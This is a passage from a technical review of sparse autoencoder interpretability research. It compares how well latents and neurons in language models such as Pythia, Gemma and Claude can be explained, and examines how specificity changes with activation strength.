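*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) uses the weights to describe latents without any sample of text. Comparing a latent's encoder direction with the model's vectors for input tokens shows which tokens tend to activate it. Passing its decoder direction through the model's final linear map shows which next tokens it makes more likely. Liu and Deng also pass the decoder direction into the next attention block, where each token's query is matched against other tokens' keys to determine how much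 it attends to them. A latent can change a token's query or its key.

A latent counts as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and its scores are concentrated on few tokens. Judged by predicted tokens, about 24 per cent of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 26 per cent in Gemma-2-9B are semantic, averaged over layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share is near zero in the first layers and over 50 per cent in the last. The pattern reverses when latents are judged by input tokens, with many semantic latents in early layers and hardly any after the first third of the model. Early latents seem to specialise in recognising the current token and late ones in predicting the next.

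These percentages do not estimate how many latents have a meaning. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median of one layer, so at most half of that layer's latents could pass. The spelling criterion also excludes many clear concepts, such as a latent for colours, because "red" and "green" are spelled differently. A language model's classifications closely matched these, but they were based on the same lists of tokens, so they could not correct for this.

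The experiments on the model's behaviour are more persuasive. Liu and Deng switched off semantic latents one at a time and measured how much the score of each latent's most associated token changed. They compared each latent with a non-semantic one of similar size that was active at the same position. The semantic latent had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer and model. Similar tests measured effects on attention. Latents that the weights linked to an attention query had a median effect at least 43 times that of their matched controls. For latents linked to a key, the median effect was at least 9 times that of the controls.

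In Gemma, the latents most involved in attention were less often semantic. Such a latent may fire on tokens with no obvious common property and still reliably direct attention to the same sort of target. Even if its effect never varied, it would score low on a specificity measure based on a description of the tokens that trigger it.

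## What Cunningham et al. found in 2023

If latents are more specific than neurons, a short description should fit them better. Cunningham and colleagues tested this in September 2023. They had one language model describe the units of another, then measured how well each description predicted when its unit fired.

Cunningham et al. worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M, which has six layers, and Pythia-410M, which has 24. They trained their autoencoders on 5 million to 50 million activation vectors, collected by running the models on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Training one autoencoder took less than an hour on a single GPU.

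### Describing a unit and scoring the description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had devised the scoring method for neurons a few months earlier, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They published GPT-4's explanations of all 307,200 neurons in a GPT-2 model. Just over 1,000 of the explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8.

Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to each unit as follows:

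1. They took a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They recorded the unit's activation on every token and rescaled the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. From the 20 fragments with the highest activations, they gave five to GPT-4, along with the activation on each token, and asked it to explain when the unit fires.
3. They gave the explanation to GPT-3.5 and asked it to predict the activation on every token of ten other fragments. Five of these activated the unit strongly, and five were random fragments in which its activation varied at least a little.
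4. They calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual activations over these 640 tokens. This is the unit's autointerpretability score.

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relation. GPT-3.5 made the predictions because the method requires the probabilities of a model's possible answers, which OpenAI's public interface did not provide for GPT-4. Cunningham and colleagues skipped any unit whose activation varied in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments, so the scores exclude the rarest latents.

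Predicting activations token by token is expensive. The research group EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own pipeline, which uses an open model. Even so, Templeton and colleagues used a similar approach for latents in Claude, according to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024).

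A good score does not guarantee that a unit is specific. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies a stricter test to the explanations that Bills and colleagues had collected, checking whether a neuron fires on all the text that fits its explanation and on no other text. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates. The neurons also had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts named in their explanations.

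One reason for the discrepancy is that strong activations dominate a correlation. Suppose a latent's activation is 10 on ten of the 640 tokens, all of them apostrophes, and 1 on a hundred unrelated tokens. If the explanation is "apostrophes", a good predictor will output 10 for the apostrophes and 0 for everything else. The correlation is 0.96, although only 9 per cent of the tokens that activate the latent are apostrophes.

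### Latents and four alternatives

Cunningham and colleagues compared latents from dictionaries with an R of 2 to residual coordinates, random directions, PCA components and ICA components, scoring 150 units of each kind. For the coordinates and random directions, they replaced negative values with zero so that these units, like latents, could only be active or inactive.

In the early layers of Pythia-70M, latents scored far higher than any alternative, but their advantage shrank with depth. At layer 4, the fifth of six, ICA scored about as well, and in the last layer the latents were barely ahead. Residual coordinates were no easier to explain than random directions, as expected if the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary.

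ICA might have done better with more data. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on only about 4 million residual vectors because it was slow. In a comment on *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, the post announcing the results, one co-author said the autoencoders had received 10 to 50 times as much data. He doubted that more data would help ICA much, since it cannot learn an overcomplete dictionary, but he did not rule out a better result.

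An average can hide a wide range. These are the first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary, whose order is arbitrary, with GPT-4's descriptions in shortened form:

| Description | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of people's names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, with weaker activity on names and some nouns | 0.57 |
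| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

The explanations' scores average 0.31, and the best explanation, at 0.57, accounts for only about a third of the variance in its latent's activation (0.57² ≈ 0.32). That latent also appears to be polysemantic, because its description combines a number with names. It can still score well if its strongest activations are mostly on the number 5.

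Cunningham and colleagues suggest several reasons for the low scores in late layers. Autoencoders may work less well there, or the features may be more complex. Late latents may also be easier to explain by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 could not see. Bills and colleagues had already found that language models sometimes miss patterns that depend on the previous or next token.

One latent in the last layer supports the explanation based on outputs. When Cunningham and colleagues passed its direction through the model's final linear map, the highest-scoring tokens were all forms of closing bracket. This makes the last layer's weak result somewhat less damaging, but one example doesn't show that most latents there have a clear meaning.

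### The comparison with MLP neurons

The main comparison uses residual coordinates, which are not neurons in the strict sense because they have no non-linearity of their own. Cunningham and colleagues tested neurons separately by training autoencoders on the activations inside Pythia's MLPs. They describe the results as mixed. Many latents were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others never fired.

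Large numbers of dead latents appeared even when α was zero, so the sparsity penalty was not their only cause. Cunningham and colleagues attribute them partly to the MLP's non-linearity, which leaves much of the space of possible activations unused, so a latent can easily get stuck where it rarely fires. Dead latents were less of a problem in the residual stream, where dictionaries with a suitable α could be at least four times overcomplete before latents began to die.

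As a result, the MLP comparison used dictionaries with an R of 1, which have as many latents as the layer has neurons, and fewer once dead latents are excluded. The finding that latents are easier to explain than neurons therefore comes from dictionaries that were not overcomplete. It is still evidence for sparse directions over the neuron axes, but it does not test the full argument, in which the dictionary has to separate more features than the layer has neurons.

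### Checks on the scores

Mixing strong and random fragments can inflate a unit's score. *AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, an earlier post from the same project, reports that many coordinates in the residual stream had high scores on the mixture but low or zero correlation within any single fragment. According to *Explainer—AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, some directions stayed high throughout a fragment. GPT-4's explanation was good enough to tell such a fragment from a random one, but it did not explain why activation varied from token to token.

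The effect can be large. Suppose a coordinate averages 7 in the strong fragments and 1 in the random ones, with a standard deviation of 2 across tokens in both. A predictor that outputs 7 for every token in a strong fragment and 1 for every token in a random one achieves a correlation of 0.83 on the mixture, even though it can't predict any variation within a fragment. In the early experiments, latents beat every baseline on strong and random fragments separately, but not on the mixture.

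Cunningham and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring using only random fragments. All the scores fell considerably, but the latents still did better than the alternatives, especially in the early layers. The small sample probably explains part of the fall. If a latent fires strongly on one token in 10,000, a random sample of 640 tokens has only about a 6 per cent chance of including such a token. Latents fire less often than the other units, so the small sample probably puts them at a disadvantage.

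The latents' advantage could also come from their thresholds. A PCA component is positive on half of the space, while a latent with a negative bias is active in a smaller region. To make the comparison fairer, Cunningham and colleagues allowed only K of the PCA or ICA components to be active on each token, where K was the average L0 of an autoencoder at the same layer. This closed only a small part of the gap. In the earlier post, the latents also kept their advantage after their biases were removed.

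Both results suggest that the directions matter more for the score than the thresholds do. This is compatible with the earlier calculation, in which a latent without a bias was useless as a detector. Removing a bias adds many weak activations, which ruin specificity but affect a correlation much less.

Overcompleteness does not explain the advantage either, because dictionaries with R below 1 scored about as well as larger ones. This weakens any argument for superposition based directly on the success of autoencoders.

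Cunningham and colleagues also found that latents with occasional very high activations tended to score slightly better. The correlation with score was about 0.2 for skew, which measures how lopsided a distribution is. For kurtosis, which measures how heavy its tails are, they report 0.24 in the text and 0.15 in a table. These correlations are small, but they fit a simple account of interference, in which small overlaps with many other features add up to roughly a bell curve. A direction that matches a real feature should then stand out through rare, large values. ICA looks for distributions that differ from a bell curve, which may be why it was the best of the alternatives.

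All of these checks used trained models. They cannot show whether an autoencoder would find equally explainable latents in a model with random weights.

### The apostrophe latents

To see what individual latents respond to, Cunningham and colleagues counted the tokens that activated each one at each level of strength. This method works only for latents that respond to a small set of tokens. The researchers found such latents for full stops, "the" and line breaks, and examined one for apostrophes in detail.

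Most tokens that activate this latent are apostrophes, especially when the activation is strong. Weaker activations include other punctuation. The latent does not fire on every apostrophe, because two other latents cover those in words such as "I'll" and "don't". When Cunningham and colleagues removed its contribution from the hidden state, the next-token score for "s" fell most, which makes sense for a latent that detects the apostrophe in "let's". About 12,000 other scores also fell, but the paper's chart includes only those that fell by more than 0.1.

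They compared this latent with the residual coordinate that best represented apostrophes. That coordinate ranked tenth among those the latent draws on, and the nine above it had no apostrophes among their strongest activations. Apostrophes made up a large share of the coordinate's strong activations but only a very small share of its middle and low ones, so anyone who saw only its strongest examples could mistake it for an apostrophe detector. The latent's weaker activations are at least on related tokens.

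Both examples are hand-picked. To find the apostrophe latent, Cunningham and colleagues ran a sentence through the model and looked at which latents were most active on its last apostrophe. One of the top latents responded mainly to a single residual coordinate with extreme values, and another responded to apostrophes after "O", as in "O'Brien". They chose the next most active latent after these. The example shows that such latents exist, but not how common they are. In their announcement, they say they also found latents for whole contexts, such as medical text and German, so the method isn't limited to finding latents for particular tokens.

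### Replacing a name

Another experiment required no descriptions. Cunningham and colleagues ran the model on a sentence that says Alice and Bob went to the store and stops just before naming the person Alice gave a snack to. The model should predict "Bob". They also ran a version with Vanessa in place of Bob. They then tried to edit as few latents as possible to make the model treat the original sentence as if it were about Vanessa.

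At each token, the edited hidden state is

x′ = x + Σⱼ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)fⱼ

Here cⱼ is the coefficient of latent j in the original sentence, c̄ⱼ is its coefficient in the Vanessa sentence, and fⱼ is its direction. The sum includes only the latents chosen for editing. A search algorithm ranked the latents so that each additional one usually brought the predictions closer to the target, as measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical.

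At layer 11 of Pythia-410M, editing latents required fewer and smaller changes than editing PCA components to get equally close to the target. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty (α = 0) had no such advantage, which is good evidence that the penalty caused it. PCA was the only alternative method in this test, so the result supports the claim that sparse latents isolate a behaviour better than PCA components do, but doesn't show how they compare with neurons.

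PCA did better when the number of edits was unlimited, because editing all of its components turns the original hidden state into the target one exactly, while editing every autoencoder latent leaves the original reconstruction error in place.

### What the dictionaries left out

Cunningham and colleagues measured the effect of this error on ordinary text by replacing the hidden states at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions. The model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, so it became roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the loss rose by ln(40/25), or 0.47. This increase is substantial, which means the autoencoder that produced the clear latents does not fully capture the hidden state.

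The team's preliminary work on GPT-2 Small went better. They trained an autoencoder partly to preserve the model's predictions, and perplexity rose by only 2.6 with about 60 latents active per token. They did not know whether better training would eliminate this increase or whether some features do not correspond to directions. They also warned that even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't prove that each latent is monosemantic.

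The trade-off between sparsity and accuracy was smooth as α varied, with no bend to suggest a natural number of active latents. Cunningham and colleagues took this as some evidence that no single sparse decomposition is correct, but said that confirming it would take many more experiments.

### Evidence about strong activations

According to *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), early work by Cunningham and colleagues showed that latents have very interpretable activations, especially in the highest quantiles. These quantiles are equal-sized groups of a latent's activating examples, ranked by activation strength. But Cunningham and colleagues did not report scores by quantile in the October 2023 version of their paper, and they make no claim about activation strength in its abstract. The version at ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, has the same abstract but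 lists Robert Huben as first author.

Their evidence on the question is indirect. The main scores mix strong and random fragments, so a high score may largely reflect how well an explanation fits the strong activations. Scores drop on random fragments, which could be because the explanations fit weak activations less well or because these samples contain few strong activations. The token counts for the apostrophe latent are more direct evidence. They show that as activation weakens, fewer of the tokens are apostrophes and more are other punctuation. Such counts cover only a few latents, chosen because they respond to a small set of tokens.

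Cunningham et al. also relied on strong activations when they analyzed how latents influence one another. To find what triggers the latent for closing brackets, they took 20 contexts in which it reached at least half of its maximum activation, switched off latents in the previous layer one at a time, and recorded how far its activation fell. Repeating this layer by layer produced a tree of causes in which many latents had similar meanings. The tree explains why the latent fires strongly, but its weak activations may have other causes. Testing whether weak activations are as interpretable as strong ones requires a separate score for each range of strength, which later studies provide.

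### Separating labelled concepts

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, used labelled text instead of written explanations. Their five datasets had labels for parts of speech, named entity types, news topics, emotions and encyclopedia categories. They compared autoencoder latents in Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1 with coordinates of the hidden state, which they call neurons. This is another comparison with the easier baseline.

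Cunningham et al. first listed the 80 units (residual coordinates or dictionary latents) with the highest average activation for each concept and measured how much the lists overlapped. For the four parts of speech, about 38 per cent of the listed coordinates were on every list, compared with about 18 per cent of the listed latents from a dictionary of 16,000. Dictionaries of 65,000 latents had less overlap on every dataset. Some of the overlap among coordinates may have little to do with concepts, because if a few coordinates always take extreme values, as Elhage and colleagues found in another model, they will be on every list.

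Their second measure takes activation strength into account. For each unit, they estimated the distribution of activations for every concept and then calculated

JSD = H(M) − (H₁ + … + Hₖ)/k

Here H₁ to Hₖ are the entropies of the k distributions, and H(M) is the entropy of their average. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The result, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if a unit behaves identically for all concepts, and reaches log₂ k if the distributions never overlap. Taking the square root and dividing by √(log₂ k) gives a separability score between 0 and 1. The averages for Gemma were:

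| Dataset | Coordinates | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

Latents score highest on every dataset, but part of the gap may come from how the score treats units that rarely fire. Any unit whose activations all belong to one concept scores 1, so a latent that fires only once would score 1 automatically. With four equally common concepts, a latent that fires three times at random would have a one in 16 chance of scoring 1. Residual coordinates are almost never exactly zero, so they can hardly benefit from this rule. A larger dictionary may benefit more if it contains more latents that rarely fire.

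Separability also differs from specificity. A unit that always fires at strength 2 for sport, 5 for business and 8 for politics would have perfectly separate distributions for these topics, while responding to all three. Fereidouni and colleagues are willing to call such a unit monosemantic, but knowing only that it is active would not tell a reader which topic is present. The specificity score also depends on the labels. A latent that fires on both football injuries and chess openings would look perfectly specific if the dataset labelled both as sport. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) calls this need for external labels the main limitation of such measures.

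A practical test gives stronger evidence for latents. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove one concept from the model while keeping the others, and scored each attempt by how much more accuracy fell for the target concept than for the rest. Their own method weakens each activation according to the probability that the target concept produced it. On news topics, it scored 0.347 with coordinates and 0.601 with a dictionary of 65,000 latents. Across the Gemma experiments, latents did better in 38 of 40 comparisons.

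The advantage disappeared when they switched the selected units off completely, with latents doing better in only 19 of the 40 comparisons. If every selected latent had responded only to the target concept, switching it off should have worked well. Some of the latents probably responded to several concepts at different strengths, or responded to nearly all text and were selected because they were so active.

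### Neurons as a stronger baseline

Arora and colleagues, at Stanford and the research organisation Transluce, compared latents with real MLP neurons by counting how many of each a circuit needed. A circuit is a set of units that accounts for a particular behaviour. About 200 neurons were enough for verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, similar to the number of latents needed. The comparison favoured autoencoders, because their circuits could include the reconstruction error as an additional unit. Tests on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B supported the same conclusion.

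Arora and colleagues also examined questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Their method found 257 influential neurons for this question. They selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. For five of the six groups, changing the group's activity altered the model's top prediction in a way that fit the group's supposed role. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

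This is good evidence that neurons can have recognisable effects, but Arora and colleagues did not measure how often their neurons fired on unrelated text. Some descriptions match the assigned roles only loosely. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the group for saying "Austin" is associated with words that end in "un". A full circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

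Arora and colleagues' criticism of earlier comparisons is still persuasive. Researchers often used the MLP's output as the neuron baseline, and recent circuit studies had no proper neuron baseline. Arora and colleagues also suggest that newer MLP designs may produce sparser neuron activity. If so, results from small models of 2023 could underestimate how interpretable neurons are in current models.

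Training a model to use few neurons can make those neurons much easier to describe. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a model in which a TopK rule limits neuron activity, with K set to 8. For each of 100 neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from the contexts that activated the neuron most strongly, then used it to predict whether the neuron was active in each of 20 new examples. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The average was 0.866 for the sparse model, 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width and 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same loss.

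This suggests that sparsity can make units easier to interpret without a separate autoencoder. OpenAI had similarly found in 2023 that changing a model's activation function could improve explanation scores. But the constraint has to be applied during training, which Cunningham and colleagues considered difficult for the most capable models, whereas an autoencoder can be applied to an existing model. The new test chose its active examples in proportion to activation strength, so how well the descriptions fit weak activations remains unclear.

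## How interpretability changes with activation strength

A latent may fire at strength 0.1 on one token and 10 on another, and the same description may not fit both. To check, researchers sort the latent's activations by strength and score different parts of the range separately. They can divide the range into intervals of equal width, such as 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and so on up to a maximum of 10, or into quantiles, which each contain the same number of activations (called deciles when there are ten).

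### Quantiles and intervals

When weak activations greatly outnumber strong ones, dividing the range of strengths into ten equal intervals groups activations very differently from dividing them into deciles. Suppose a latent fires 20,000 times, its strongest activation is about 10, and the share of activations above any strength s is e⁻ˢ. The lowest interval then contains 63 per cent of the activations, while the top five together contain 0.7 per cent. The top decile starts at a strength of 2.3, so it covers more than three-quarters of the range. With a heavier tail, the maximum would be even further from a typical activation.

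Now suppose that the latent's description fits every activation above 5 and none below. The share of examples that fit depends almost entirely on how a researcher selects them:

| Selection of examples | Share that fits |
|---|---|
| The 20 strongest | 100% |
| Equal numbers from ten intervals | 50% |
| In proportion to strength | 4% |
| Equal numbers from ten quantiles | 0.7% |

Sampling equally from quantiles gives every activation the same weight, so only the last figure is the latent's specificity. Intervals are still useful for showing how interpretability varies with activation strength, since a random sample would contain hardly any strong activations. But an average over intervals can be far higher than an average over activations.

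### Top examples and the BERT illusion

A polysemantic unit can seem monosemantic when judged only by the examples that activate it most strongly, as with the residual coordinate that looked like an apostrophe detector. Bricken and colleagues report that this happens with many neurons.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how convincing such examples can be. They took about 625,000 sentences from four datasets (Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and novels) and represented each sentence by a single hidden state from BERT's last layer. They call the 768 coordinates of this vector neurons, although the coordinates are not neurons in the strict sense.

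The Quora sentences that most strongly activated coordinate 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia datasets, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who used only one of these datasets would have formed a clear but probably wrong idea of what the coordinate represents.

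Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing how the researchers had chosen each set. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets that most activated a coordinate, compared with 14 per cent of random sets. But they also found one in 82 per cent of the sets that ranked highest along a random direction. So in this model, a clear pattern among the top examples was not evidence that a direction had a meaning of its own.

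Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the arrangement of BERT's hidden states. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction often come from the same cluster. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, so the cluster changes with the dataset. The 1 per cent of Quora sentences furthest from the others filled 48 per cent of all top-ten places, but the illusion persisted when the researchers removed them. Some patterns may also have been imaginary, since the annotators differed widely in how many they found.

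This illusion concerns differences between datasets, but it is related to activation strength. The activation strengths of a coordinate's top ten sentences from two datasets overlapped in only 38 per cent of cases. In the rest, all ten sentences from one dataset activated the coordinate more strongly than all ten from the other. In those cases, the top ten from the combined datasets would show only one of the patterns, and the other would appear only at lower activation strengths.

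The full range of activations also contained information that the top examples did not reveal. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each coordinate's activations into five quantiles and counted how often common tokens occurred in each. Within a single dataset, the token's frequency rose or fell steadily across the quantiles for between 23 and 30 per cent of coordinate-token pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent of pairs showed this pattern in all four datasets, but that is still far more than expected by chance. Some coordinates therefore have a consistent relationship with certain words, even if their top ten sentences suggest something else.

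### Blind scoring across the range

Bricken and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on top examples, as they felt their earlier work had done. They divided the range from zero to each unit's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples from across them. One of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, formed a hypothesis about each unit using all its intervals, then scored how well individual intervals fit it, without knowing whether the unit was a latent or a neuron.

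Each unit could score up to 14 points. Up to five were for how well the activating tokens fitted the hypothesis, and up to three each were for the rater's confidence in the hypothesis, how specific it was, and how well it matched the unit's effect on the output. The team subjectively considered units scoring above 8 quite interpretable.

Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latent intervals and 0 for neuron intervals, meaning he could not form any hypothesis about the typical neuron. These were MLP neurons, a stronger baseline than residual coordinates. But Jermyn, a member of the team, was the only rater, and he averaged only about 2.5 intervals per unit. The median of 12 also describes a typical interval, so it may overstate how interpretable a typical activation is if most activations are weak.

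A latent's stronger activation intervals matched the hypothesis about its meaning better than its weaker ones. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean their latents are not quite right, and that weak activations may hide some polysemanticity.

A larger, automated test used Anthropic's Claude 2 to explain the units and predict their activations. For each unit, Claude 2 received 49 examples, including strong, weak and random ones, and predicted activations for 60 new snippets of nine tokens each. Half of the snippets came from across the unit's range of activation strengths. The rest were random text or tokens that strongly activated the unit, placed in different contexts. The score was the Spearman correlation, which compares the rankings of the predicted and true activations. Latents scored clearly higher than neurons.

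In another test, Claude used the same explanations to predict whether a unit would make a given output token more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The activation test includes far more active examples than ordinary text does, so Bricken and colleagues also tried weighting each example by how common it is. If a latent fires on one token in 10,000 and an interval contains 1 per cent of its activations, examples from that interval get a millionth of the weight of a random example. Nearly all the weight then goes to text on which the latent is inactive, so an explanation can score well by predicting almost no activity, and even a few false alarms lower its score sharply. With this weighting, many latents' scores fell close to zero, while neurons' scores changed less. The weighted score reflects ordinary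 text but is a poor measure of how well the explanation fits when the latent fires.

### The Arabic-script latent

Written explanations were unnecessary for a few latents, because a simple program could recognise what they responded to. The most thorough analysis concerns the Arabic-script latent. For each token, Bricken and colleagues calculated

log(P(s | Arabic script) / P(s))

where s is the token, together with some of the text before it if that raises the score. A positive value means that the string is more probable in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole.

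The latent's specificity is 81 per cent overall, but it is much lower for weak activations than for strong ones. The share of Arabic script is 25 per cent when the latent is barely active and 98 per cent when its activation is above 5. Even the lower figure is about 190 times the base rate of 0.13 per cent, so the weakest activations are far from random. If specificity never exceeds 98 per cent at any activation strength, at most about a quarter of the activations can be as unspecific as the weakest ones, because a larger share would bring the overall figure below 81 per cent.

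Over 40 million tokens, the latent's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the Arabic score, with negative scores set to zero. This is high, considering that some Arabic tokens activate other latents instead. For example, the tokeniser splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and this latent typically fires only on the second, while another fires on the first.

Bricken and colleagues weighted each activation by its strength to see how much the false activations matter. With this weighting, most of the latent's total activation came from Arabic text. Removing the latent's contribution worsened the model's predictions of Arabic characters when the latent was at about half its maximum activation, and worsened them more when it was near the maximum.

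Repeating the analysis on a second model, trained on the same data from a different random starting point, produced a very similar Arabic latent. Its activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the original, but it was more specific at activation strengths between 0 and 1. This suggests that the original's poor specificity in that range comes more from the particular model or dictionary than from Arabic script itself.

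The Hebrew latent shows a similar pattern. Its strong activations are highly specific, while some of its weak activations are on text in other languages, especially those with their own scripts. Bricken and colleagues chose these latents because they were easy to test, so the percentages do not describe a typical latent.

### Specificity ratings for latents in Claude

No simple program can recognise a discussion of neuroscience, so Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus to rate examples for their latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. Each rating measured how well a latent's description fitted text that activated the latent, from 0 (completely irrelevant) to 3 (cleanly identifies the text). The researchers checked a number of the ratings by hand.

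About 1,000 activations were rated for each of four selected latents with straightforward descriptions: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. The strong activations all fitted the latent's description well, and the ratings fell as activation weakened. Many weak activations were still on related subjects, such as other bridges and other San Francisco landmarks for the Golden Gate Bridge latent. The link was sometimes remote, as when the transport latent fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which holes to put parts through.

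On the same scale, randomly chosen latents were significantly more specific than neurons from the previous layer. Latents therefore keep their advantage over neurons, despite being less specific when they activate weakly.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post by a researcher who had worked on an earlier autoencoder project, reads the same chart by quantile. The median activation of the Golden Gate Bridge latent is rated "irrelevant", so the latent's usual name does not fit most of its activations. The author estimates by eye that fewer than 10 per cent of them are strong enough for "the Golden Gate Bridge" to be a good description.

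Weak activations hardly matter in an experiment like that of Templeton and colleagues, who steered the model by fixing the latent at ten times its maximum, after which the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Weak activations matter a great deal for monitoring. The post gives the example of shutting down an AI system whenever a latent for errors in code fires too much. If most of the latent's activations have nothing to do with errors, this would cause constant false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss some real errors. The author also asks Anthropic to publish the share of activations in each interval, so that readers can see how typical the examples are.

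### Interference at different strengths

Interference can cause false activations even if a latent has exactly the right direction, as the earlier example of a negative bias showed. A similar calculation shows how specificity rises with strength. In this example, the hidden state has 512 dimensions, and a feature is present on 0.1 per cent of tokens, always at strength 1. Another 50 features are active on every token, also at strength 1, in random directions. Their combined interference along the first feature's direction has a standard deviation of √(50/512), or about 0.31, so the reading along that direction varies around 1 when the feature is present and around 0 when it is absent.

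If the interference follows a bell curve, a million tokens give these results:

| Reading | Feature present | Feature absent | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | 900 | 27,401 | 3% |
| Above 1.0 | 500 | 686 | 42% |
| Above 1.25 | 212 | 32 | 87% |

Above 0.6, false readings outnumber true ones by about thirty to one, again because the feature is so rare. Higher readings become rare much faster when the feature is absent than when it is present. For a reading of exactly r, the odds that the feature is present are

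(0.001/0.999) × exp((r − 0.5)/σ²)

where σ² is 50/512. Each increase of 0.1 in the reading multiplies the odds by about 2.8, and they become even at a reading of about 1.17.

The feature in this example is either absent or present at strength 1. A reading of 1.25 reflects positive interference, not a stronger feature. Higher readings still make it more likely that the feature is present. A rise in specificity with activation strength is therefore not enough to show that a latent measures how strongly its feature is present.

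The calculation assumes that features are independent and have random directions, but trained dictionaries often contain groups of related latents that point in similar directions. Interference from related features would be larger, and the false activations would tend to be on related text. The calculation also assumes that all features have the same strength and that the latent's encoder reads exactly along the feature's direction, although a trained encoder can tilt away from likely sources of interference. The bell-curve assumption matters most for the 87 per cent figure, which depends on events four standard deviations from the mean. With heavier tails, specificity would rise more slowly.

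### Other explanations

A latent may also point in slightly the wrong direction, as Bricken and colleagues suggest. Suppose it lies 15 degrees from the direction of feature A, tilted towards an unrelated feature B at right angles to A. Its activation is then 0.97 times the strength of A plus 0.26 times the strength of B. If each feature's strength can reach 10, B alone can produce activations of up to 2.6, and A alone up to 9.7. Activations below 2.6 could come from either feature, but any above 2.6 require A. The latent therefore looks specific to A in its top examples but polysemantic at low strengths. Better training could fix this error, whereas interference arises from how the model stores its features.

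A latent sometimes seems less specific at low activation strengths because the test for its concept is faulty. Bricken and colleagues' DNA latent seemed much less specific at low strengths, where their test often missed DNA. In a sample they checked, the latent was right in all but two of the cases where it disagreed with the test. Similarly, their tests for Arabic and Hebrew count spaces and punctuation as belonging to other scripts. A written description that is slightly too narrow can cause the same problem, and Templeton and colleagues think such errors may show up mainly at low strengths.

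A third possibility is that activation strength reflects how closely the input matches a latent's concept. The Golden Gate Bridge latent might fire strongly on the bridge itself, moderately on similar bridges and weakly on other sights in San Francisco. Its weak activations would then be correct, and the description of the latent would be too narrow because it covers only the most central examples. Templeton and colleagues consider this plausible, along with the idea that strength represents the model's confidence that a concept is present.

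The text that weakly activates a latent can help distinguish these explanations. Interference from many features should produce a wide mixture of unrelated text, while a tilt towards one other feature should produce the same second subject repeatedly. If the latent's meaning is graded, the subjects should become more distantly related as activation falls. If the test is faulty, the examples should be ones that a careful reader would accept.

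The DNA latent mostly fits the explanation of a faulty test, while the Golden Gate Bridge latent looks more like a case of graded meaning. But interference from neighbouring latents could also make the bridge latent activate weakly on other bridges, so related content alone does not show that its meaning is graded. A better test would be to change only the latent's strength and check whether the model's output shifts from one related subject to another.

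### The importance of weak activations

Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations are the most important to interpret because they have the largest effect on the model's predictions. In their one-layer model, this follows almost directly from the architecture, since a latent's effect on the next-token scores is proportional to its strength, apart from a final rescaling. They admit the argument is less secure for deeper models, where it relies on conjecture and heuristics. Templeton and colleagues make the same argument about Claude and add that they don't expect very weak activations to mean much.

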